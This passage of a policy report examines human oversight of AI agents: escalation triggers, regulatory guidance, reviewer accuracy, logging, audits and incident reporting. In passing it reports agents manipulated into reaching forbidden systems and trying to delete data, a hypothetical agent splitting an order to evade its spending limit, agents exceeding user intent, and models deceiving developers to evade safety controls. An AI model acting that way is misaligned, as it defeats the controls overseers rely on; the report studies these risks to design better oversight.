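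Conditions can also last too long. If doctors kept approving every renewal after 30,000 clean cases, patients would be paying for reviews that prevented very few errors, and the pilot would not save doctors' time, which was its main justification. To avoid both problems, the regulator should decide before the trial which results would relax the conditions and which would end the permission. Utah has done this only in part. Its signed agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks, so the company and the state can argue afterwards about whether 91% is good enough.

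### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

Conditions are hardest to enforce when the organisation that uses the system also checks it. US federal agencies are largely in this position under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

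Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to these systems. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and consult users and the public. If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using the high-impact function. As written, this rule is stricter than Utah's, which allows the state to cancel a pilot but does not require it to.

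An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt from the minimum practices, although agencies should still follow them where practicable. Utah instead supervises most heavily at the start, which makes more sense when nobody yet knows how often the system fails.

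Most of the evidence on compliance comes from the lists of AI uses and waivers that the agencies themselves publish. An earlier memorandum set similar duties with a deadline of December 2024, but agencies obtained extensions of up to a year for many of the systems it covered.

Some exceptions are also less visible than waivers. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims for possible fraud, and officials refuse nearly all the claims it flags. If the agency decides that the officials' judgement is the principal basis for the refusals, the software does not count as high-impact, and the agency needs neither the minimum practices nor a waiver. To challenge that decision, an outsider would need to know how often officials overrule the software, but the memorandum does not require agencies to publish that figure.

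## Human approval of individual actions

In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. That is practical for a few hundred cases, but many agents act far more often. AI agents at one large multinational bank monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day, or about 930 a second (葉, 2026, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that people could realistically check everything an agent does, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Most organisations that use agents therefore need an escalation rule to select the few actions that a person should review.

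### Reasons to refer an action

An escalation rule needs triggers, the conditions that make the agent stop. The table applies six common triggers to the bank's invoice agent.

| Trigger | When the agent stops | How the trigger can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The payment is over £5,000 | A fraudster splits a £20,000 invoice into five of £4,000 |
| Irreversibility | The bank could not recall the money | The bank could recall it in theory, but the recipient spends it within an hour |
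| Novelty | The agent has never paid this supplier | The supplier is familiar, but its account number is new |
| Low confidence | The agent is less than 95% sure that the invoice matches an order | The agent is 99% sure about a good forgery |
| Departure from scope | The agent tries to open payroll records | The bank never defined the scope clearly |
| A person's request | A supplier disputes a refusal to pay | The supplier does not know that it can ask |

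Low confidence is a weak trigger for human approval in cases of fraud, because a forger who copies a real order also copies the features that make the agent confident. It is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as those caused by a blurred scan. Even then, the bank should first check that the agent's confidence has matched its accuracy, so that about 95% of the past payments it rated as 95% certain were correct.

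An affected person who asks for a review can provide a fact that nobody at the bank knows, such as that the supplier never changed its account. Data protection rules on automated decisions sometimes also give the person a legal right to a review.

### Guidance on AI agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, consulted in June 2026 on draft practices for banks and other financial firms. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an AI agent's original scope. For transactions above a value that each firm sets, it suggests approval by one person or by two (dual authorisation).

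The FSB's draft also recommends that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve whatever an agent proposes ("rubber-stamping"), and those who override it often enough to suggest that the agent may be at fault. Reviewers need the ability, the authority and an incentive to intervene. The bank employee who spent nine seconds on each referral had the authority, but could not see the supplier's old account number and probably had an incentive to clear the queue.

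The final version came out on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. According to 葉, it also introduces the idea of "least agency", giving an agent only the authority and access its task requires. The practices remain voluntary. JPMorgan Chase had already listed escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions among its own practices in its reply to the FSB.

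The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". This was sensible. A bank can give a new clerk a £5,000 limit because it knows roughly what mistakes clerks make, and a clerk who makes one will usually notice or be told before making a hundred more. An agent may misread its instructions in a way no clerk would, and repeat the error across every customer within a minute.

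An escalation rule is also weak if it exists only in the agent's instructions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A safer design puts the stop in the payment software, which blocks any large payment without a code that only staff can issue. The FSB's draft includes a version in which agents have no direct access to payment systems and a person carries out the transaction.

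The UK FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of firms and technology companies that build agents. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the system. They must understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs. The FCA also says that a bank whose customer uses an outside agent should work out how to recognise the agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

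Under FCA guidance for consumers, a customer can approve each transaction or let an AI agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes one way to set such a limit, a capped "AI wallet". If the wallet holds £200, that is the most the customer can lose from it, however many bad purchases the agent makes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance published by the FCA in July 2026, calls for consumers to be able to grant authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable.

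In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance that covers agents in every industry. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as deleting data or making a payment, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own triggers for approval, such as a spending limit. The framework also advises firms to show reviewers a short explanation in context instead of a long log, which reviewers may not read.

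### When a review is worth its cost

None of this guidance tells a bank where to set its limit, but simple arithmetic can help. Suppose an action has a chance p of being wrong, and an error would cause a loss L that nobody could recover. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share d of errors prevents p × L × d of it, and the review costs c in staff time and delay. The bank should refer the action when

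p·L·d > c

If 0.2% of payments are mistaken, reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes and each review costs £3, a review breaks even when a mistake would lose the bank £2,500. If reviewers catch only 10% of mistakes, the break-even loss rises to £15,000, so the bank should refer fewer payments to bad reviewers than to good ones. If the bank can usually recover 80% of a mistaken payment, it loses only a fifth, so the £2,500 threshold corresponds to a payment of £12,500.

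Most triggers in the table are signs that one of these quantities is unusually high. Large or irreversible payments have a high L. New payees, low confidence and departures from scope suggest a high p. If payments to new accounts are wrong 2% of the time, ten times the normal rate, their break-even loss falls to £250. A bank with a single limit of £5,000 for all payments would therefore ask its staff to approve too many routine payments and too few payments to new accounts.

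Reviewers sometimes block good payments. If they wrongly block 1% of them and each mistake costs £50 in late fees and annoyance, a review costs about 50p more and the break-even loss rises from £2,500 to about £2,900. Dual authorisation has diminishing returns. If each of two reviewers independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, so the second adds 24 percentage points. A second review at £3 is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed £6,250.

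Adding a second reviewer assumes that the two reviewers will make different mistakes. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's account number and neither reviewer can see the previous one, both will miss the fraud. If the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the payment, they may barely check it.

The same calculation supports the capped wallet. If approving a purchase takes 50p worth of a customer's time, and p and d are as before, the break-even loss is about £417, so no purchase from a £200 wallet is worth interrupting the customer for. However, this treats the purchases as independent. A faulty agent could waste the whole £200 on a series of small purchases, so the cap provides most of the protection.

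### Why more referrals can catch fewer errors

The formula holds d fixed, but each extra referral leaves reviewers less attention for the others. Suppose a bank's agent makes 200 payments a day where an error would lose £20,000 and 1,800 where an error would lose £3,000. The error rate is 0.2% for both. If reviewers see only the 200 larger payments and catch 60% of the errors, they prevent an average loss of £4,800 a day.

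Each smaller payment also seems worth referring, because a review would prevent an expected loss of £3.60 and cost £3. But if the bank sends all 2,000 payments to the same reviewers, they have a tenth of the time for each. If their catch rate falls to 10%, they prevent only £1,880 of losses a day. The extra referrals reduce losses only if the catch rate stays above about 26%. The bank should therefore work out how many cases its reviewers can examine properly and refer only that many, starting with the riskiest.

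Reviewers also get worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewers could miss a larger share of them. The bank's error rate of 0.2% is even lower than the 1% in the study, although checking an invoice against a record is a different task from searching a picture.

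### How well people review AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

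The experiment was small and used written cases, and the doctors bore no responsibility for a real patient. But the advice was wrong in half of the cases, which should have made errors easier to suspect than in a hospital where the software is nearly always right. The doctors also had far more training than most people who approve AI actions.

The design of the review can also affect how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A bank that requires a written explanation for every refusal, but only a click for an approval, may get the same result. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it, so a firm that staffs its review team with AI enthusiasts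 may miss more errors.

Making an agent's actions easier to review can help people less than they think. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display of the steps taken by an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

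Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, or they may have become careless about approvals and so had more to interrupt. The figures do not show how far each explanation applies because they leave out the mistakes that users missed.

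Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. The warning is plausible, but the 93% approval rate is poor evidence for it. If 0.2% of an agent's payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.8%. The FSB's advice to investigate reviewers who consistently approve has the same problem, because the best and worst reviewers can have almost the same approval rate.

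A firm can measure d, the share of errors its reviewers catch, directly by planting errors. If the bank adds 50 fake bad invoices to the queue over a few months and its reviewers stop 30, they catch about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The bank must ensure that no planted payment goes out, and the fakes must resemble the frauds it is worried about. Reviewers who know that some cases are tests may also pay more attention to the real ones.

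Software can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic gave Claude Code users the option of having another AI system judge actions instead of being asked for permission. In Anthropic's tests, this system blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. If a similar check cost a penny and caught 83% of payment errors, it would be worthwhile where an error would lose about £6 or more. But 52 cases is a small sample, and an AI reviewer may overlook the same problems as the agent it checks. A bank could use one to screen every payment and have staff review those it flags and a random sample of the rest.

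### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion. No AI was involved, but the order passed through the same kinds of control that firms now use for AI agents.

Some of Citigroup's limits were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and these stopped $255 billion of the order. Other limits only produced warnings. A pop-up listed 711 of them, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed them all at once. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually during the day. It had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order. In 2024 two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup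 a total of £61.6 million.

The warnings failed for reasons that would also apply to an agent's approval screen. The person reviewing the order had made the mistake and still believed the order was for $58 million. The list of 711 warnings also obscured the most important fact, that the total was more than 7,000 times too large. A single line giving the total might well have worked. A second person would probably have noticed the error, but the simplest solution was a hard block on the size of the whole order, which the FCA found Citigroup lacked.

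The algorithm sold slowly, which limited the damage. If it had sold everything in the first minute, there would have been nothing left to cancel. A limit on how fast an agent can act is therefore useful even if nobody approves its individual actions, as long as someone is watching.

The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires automatic checks of this kind from brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so through them. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's controls must check it against limits on credit or capital and reject it if it is clearly the wrong size or price or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must control the checks itself instead of relying on the customer's software, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, whose faulty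 software sent millions of unintended orders in 2012.

The rule shows that every action can be checked in advance without a human approving each one. A computer can compare an order with a limit in a tiny fraction of a second and does not get tired. The credit limits also apply to a customer's total orders, so a thousand small orders can trigger them even if no single order would. However, brokers set the limits themselves, and can nominally comply by setting one too high to stop anything. Automatic checks also work only for mistakes that someone can describe in advance. A limit can catch an order 7,000 times too large, but not a sensible-looking order to buy shares in the wrong company.

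### Live face recognition

The EU's AI Act requires a court or independent authority to approve each police use of live face recognition. It can give approval only where national law allows the use, and only for certain purposes, including finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack and locating a suspect in a serious crime. It must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate, and the permission must limit the time, the area and the people sought.

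In an urgent case, the police can start first and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. This exception is hard to avoid, since a kidnapper may leave a station while a judge reads the file. But an operation at a football match may last only four hours, so it could finish before anyone asks for approval. Deleting the data afterwards does not undo an arrest or the questioning of someone who was misidentified. The exception therefore replaces prior approval with later review for short operations, and later review in effect becomes the normal rule for a police force that uses the exception often. Counting the requests made after the cameras were already on would show how often a force relies on it.

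The judge's approval and the officer's check on a match also address different errors. A judge can refuse an operation that is too broad, but cannot foresee that the software will mistake one particular person for another. The Act generally requires two trained people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate. Separately, nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the software's output.

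Officers who check facial recognition matches may rarely see a wrong one. London's Metropolitan Police, whose operations do not need a judge's approval, reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. The error rate is low, but with about 96 arrests for every false alert, an officer could easily start to treat an alert as proof. The referral formula is little help in deciding whether to involve a judge, because the main harm is to the privacy and liberty of people who did nothing wrong. A legislature can reasonably require a judge's approval even for an operation that would never produce a false match.

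### A target every 86 seconds

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of at least one every 86 seconds. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. One officer approving every target in turn would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while 50 teams working in parallel would each have had up to 72 minutes per target. Staff may also have checked some targets weeks before the war. The total matters less than how many people had authority to approve a strike and what they had to look at.

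US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive covers weapons, and software that recommends a target for an officer to strike with an ordinary missile is not an autonomous weapon. In that case, the main protection is the general duty under the law of war to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

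Who reviewed the Minab strike, and how carefully, is still disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Having a human make the final decision does not show that the review was careful, since that decision can be made in nine seconds.

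In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

If outdated intelligence did cause the Minab strike, giving the reviewers more time might not have prevented it. An officer who spent an hour studying an old record of a military building would still approve the strike, just as the bank employee would have approved the fraudulent payment after an hour looking at the same screen. The reviewer would have needed a recent image, or a rule that sent any target with old imagery back for review. Investigators could test this explanation with a record of what the screen showed at the time of approval, how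 old the information was, and who had warned about it.

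## Records that make AI actions traceable

The controls that come after an action depend on records. To find the nine-second reviews at the bank, auditors needed the times at which employees opened and approved each payment. The bank knew which of the agent's powers to suspend because its logs showed several payments going to the same new account. A customer who sues has to show whose software sent the money, so better records raise the chance of a suit in Shavell's model. Records do not prevent harm by themselves, however. A record of what the reviewing officer saw would not have saved anyone at the school in Minab, and a bank's software can log a fraudulent payment perfectly without stopping it.

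### A record of one purchase

Logging means recording events. Traceability links an event to the authority behind it and to its result. Explainability is the ability to say why a system acted, and attribution means identifying who or what was responsible. Suppose a joinery firm's agent orders oak boards. A short record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 14:32:07, order 8841 to a timber merchant, 60 boards, £1,180 | Logging |
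| Authority | Timber orders up to £1,500, permission given by the workshop manager on 3 March | Traceability |
| Result | Payment 5520; boards delivered the next day | Traceability |
| Information received | 09:00 stock list showing 4 boards | Explainability and attribution |
| Stated reason | "Stock is below the minimum of 20" | Explainability |
| Software involved | Firm's purchasing agent, version 3.1; outside supplier's stock agent, version 2.4 | Attribution |

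The warehouse held 40 boards, but the stock agent had dropped a zero. The first three fields show that the purchasing agent placed an order within its limit. An investigator can use the stock list and software versions to trace the error to the supplier's agent. The record cannot establish whether the joinery firm had a duty to check the count.

The stated reason is the least reliable entry because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with why it acted. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may produce both the action and its justification. The stock list is better evidence because it shows what information the agent had.

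### Legal duties to keep records

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to data protection law. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same minimum for deployers.

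The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, but the Act sets a minimum for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The minimum leaves out searches that found nothing. This protects passers-by, but it may also prevent an auditor from checking how often the cameras missed a wanted person.

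None of this applies to the timber order or the bank's invoice agent, since neither system is high-risk. Securities law covers ordinary transactions much more fully. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, high-frequency trading firms must record every order, including those they cancel. Firms must also report completed trades to a regulator by the end of the next working day, and each report must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The regulator therefore has its own record of who or what made the decision before any dispute begins.

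UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems to have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These entries help to show whether the driver or the car was in control, but not why the car failed to brake. German law adds rules on keeping and sharing such data.

| Record | Who holds it | How long | Who may see it |
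|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI in the EU | The provider or deployer that controls them | At least six months | Supervisors, on a reasoned request |
| High-frequency trading orders in the EU | The trading firm | Five years | Financial regulators, on request |
| Automated-driving data in Germany | The car; its registered keeper arranges access | Six months, or three years after an accident | Traffic authorities, and people who need it for a claim after an accident |

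The German rule suits injured people best, because an accident extends the retention period and gives them access to the records. The AI Act gives an affected person no direct right to the logs, although the GDPR lets people request their personal data. If a job applicant first suspects discrimination after seven months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

### What an audit needs

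*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for a defensible audit. The record must describe each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it ("action recoverability"). It must also cover the events around the action, such as refusals, retries and approvals ("lifecycle coverage"). An auditor must be able to decide from the record whether the agent broke a rule ("policy checkability") and trace the chain of people and software behind the action ("responsibility attribution"). The auditor must also be able to tell whether anyone has altered the record ("evidence integrity").

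Suppose the purchasing agent first tried to place an order for £2,360. The payment software blocked it for exceeding the £1,500 limit, and the agent then placed two orders for £1,180 each. A log of completed purchases would show two permitted orders, and only a record of the blocked attempt would reveal that the agent got round its limit.

A missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. If orders over £1,500 need a manager's approval but approvals are not recorded, the log will not show whether the agent complied, however many entries it has.

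Nian and colleagues support their case with three tests:

- They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. This is indirect evidence, since the scan looked for security flaws and did not measure the quality of the projects' records.
- They put a checkpoint in front of agents' tool calls. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also produced signed records, and the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.
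- They tried to work out which agent had written each part of a text after the logs had gone, using statistical signals hidden in the wording. The method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly across the settings tested, but in a test that stripped out all agent identifiers, its accuracy at naming agents was only 21–24%. It also works only if someone added the signals when the agents wrote the text.

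The second test matters most for policy, because it weakens the argument that good records would slow agents down. Even in that test, the records were better at capturing which agent made the call than the chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a working system.

### Finding the step that failed

When several agents work together, it can be hard to find the mistake that caused a failure, even with a full log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a method must identify the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, and the agent that made it. The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

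People find the task hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per case, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them. The benchmark's answers therefore depend partly on judgement.

Later methods do much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, correctly identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the step in 52.7% by mapping how each step used information from earlier ones. But results vary with the kind of system. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, found the right step in 55.2% of cases from automatically assembled teams of agents but only 29.3% of those from a hand-built system. The hand-built system's logs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the automatically assembled teams.

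A method with 72.3% accuracy still identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. If the agents belong to different companies, a claim could be brought against the wrong company. These methods are useful for helping an engineer decide where to look first, but they are too inaccurate to settle a lawsuit.

Failures are hard to attribute partly because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what the agents produced but not what they received, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. In their own set of 220 failures, adding the inputs and details of the system's design raised accuracy from 17% to 30% in identifying the step at fault and from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent. The joinery firm's investigator would have similar trouble without the stock list.

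Some high scores are also weak evidence that a method can find real faults. Deng and colleagues identified the faulty step 80.3% of the time on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted errors into agents' work. For two of the systems in that benchmark, Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a simple classifier could spot 95–100% of the inserted errors by reading each step's reasoning in isolation. But an error such as the wrong stock count looks normal until someone compares it with what is in the warehouse.

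Sometimes no single step causes a failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failures by AI customer service agents. By rerunning the tasks, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. A method that must always attribute failure to one step will still select one in these cases.

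### When someone disputes the log

Engineers who debug their own system can usually trust its logs, but in a lawsuit each company has a reason to claim that another changed or invented an entry. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for such disputes.

In Audita, each agent signs its messages with a digital key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, the system condenses the new messages into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any of them. The software supplier, the operator, the insurer and the regulator each keep a copy of the hash, so none of them can secretly rewrite the record.

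To assign responsibility, Audita first discards commands whose effects did not lead to the harm. It then changes the remaining commands and reruns the events to see whether the harm still occurs. A command that caused the harm alone scores 1. If two agents each sent a command that would have been enough alone, each command scores ½. Audita separately checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance. The purchasing agent in the timber example would count as a cause of the unnecessary order, but it would not be at fault if its only duty was to follow the stock list.

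In simulated accidents, forged entries in an unsigned log caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials. The same forgeries did not change the verdict when the log was signed. Deleting entries made Audita less certain, but it still flagged each deletion, and the range of responsibility it reported always included the true value. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed nobody, while language models that read the logs named a culprit every time.

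Du and Chen designed these simulations and have not tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems. A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true, so the stock agent could sign its wrong count. Agents can also coordinate outside the recorded channel, and Audita would have no record of it. Exact reruns require software that has not changed, so they may be impossible for a company that rents a model its supplier keeps updating. On the Who&When logs, which cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 41% of cases and the right step in 32%, about as well as an ordinary language model.

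The verdict also depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, the finding of fault changed in about 70% of incidents. Signed records can therefore narrow a dispute to what each company should have done, which is still a question for a contract or a court.

### Whether more logging is better

Chen and colleagues' results are a good reason to record what agents receive as well as what they do, but the results do not show that a firm should record everything forever.

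Detailed records are usually harder to read than to store. If the bank whose agents monitor 80 million signals a day kept two kilobytes on each, six months of records would take up about 29 terabytes, which a large bank can easily afford. But someone reading one record a second would need two and a half years to get through a single day's. Long logs are also hard for software to analyse. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that selects only the steps connected to the final result. It read 66–90% less text than the most accurate rival methods and found the failing step slightly more often. A firm can therefore keep a detailed log and give investigators a much shorter one, as long as they can go back to the original.

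Privacy is a stronger objection. If the purchasing agent reads the firm's email to find quotes, a complete record of its inputs will include messages about staff illness and customers' debts. The firm could instead store a hash of each email, which would later prove which message the agent had read, as long as someone still had the message. Nian and colleagues also suggest redaction and encryption, but concede that they have not established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Regulators can sometimes manage with less personal data. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and birth years to the Consolidated Audit Trail, the US database of share and options orders.

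Records can also change the behaviour they measure. A manager could use the same timestamps that reveal nine-second reviews to rank employees by speed, which could make the reviews even shorter.

The hardest problem is that the firm holding the log is often the likely defendant. Signatures and hashes reveal changes to entries, but they are little help if the firm never recorded a blocked order or deleted the whole log after six months. A court can only order a firm to disclose records that still exist. Lawmakers could follow the German rule for cars and require firms to keep the relevant records for longer once someone reports harm.

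For that to work, the person harmed must be able to identify the action they are complaining about. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people may need only a short account of the action that affected them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. A customer with a reference number for a refused refund could then ask the retailer to preserve that record before the six months run out.

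## Monitoring, incident reports and audits

Records are of little use until someone examines them. The firm that runs a system usually monitors it, which means observing it continuously while people use it. An incident report is an account of a particular event, such as a crash or an injury, sent to an authority. An audit tests a sample of actions, or a whole system, against a stated standard. At the bank with the invoice agent, the monitoring team spotted the fraud, which the bank might then have had to report to its regulator. The auditors later compared employees' approvals with the bank's own rules.

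### Problems that appear only in use

Nian and colleagues point out that before deployment, an examiner can inspect an agent's code and configuration but not how it behaves in use. Some problems arise only later, such as drift, when a system's accuracy changes because the world around it has changed. Suppose the invoice agent reads 10,000 invoices a week and gets about ten wrong. A large supplier then redesigns its invoices, and the errors double. Before the redesign, an alarm set at 20 errors a week would have gone off by chance about once in five and a half years, but afterwards it would go off in about half of all weeks. The bank would probably learn of the problem within a fortnight, while an annual audit would take six months on average to find it.

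That alarm works only because the bank knew what to count. Incident reports are better for rare failures that nobody expected. A short trial will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases, but a system that handles two million cases a year will fail that way about 20 times a year.

Systems can also fail together when each works properly alone. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

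Audits are most useful for finding faults that are constant and hard to notice. If a hiring tool has rejected too many older applicants since its first day, its results show no drift and no single rejection looks like an incident, so someone has to compare the rejection rates with a standard. An audit of real cases can also show that staff use a tool for something its provider never tested, as happened with some of the recalled medical devices.

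### What companies must report, and how soon

Monitoring gives information to the firm, but not to the regulator or other firms that use the same system. The table lists the main reporting duties in four sets of rules.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of rights | 2 days |
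| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| US order on automated vehicles | A crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
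| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems will matter mostly from December 2027, when the delayed rules for those systems begin to apply. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths and injuries that follow from the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade safety controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

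Under a 2021 order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires crash reports from makers and operators of driverless cars and of cars with driver-assistance systems, whose software steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report driverless crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, or driver-assistance crashes in which the only notable result was that a vehicle needed towing.

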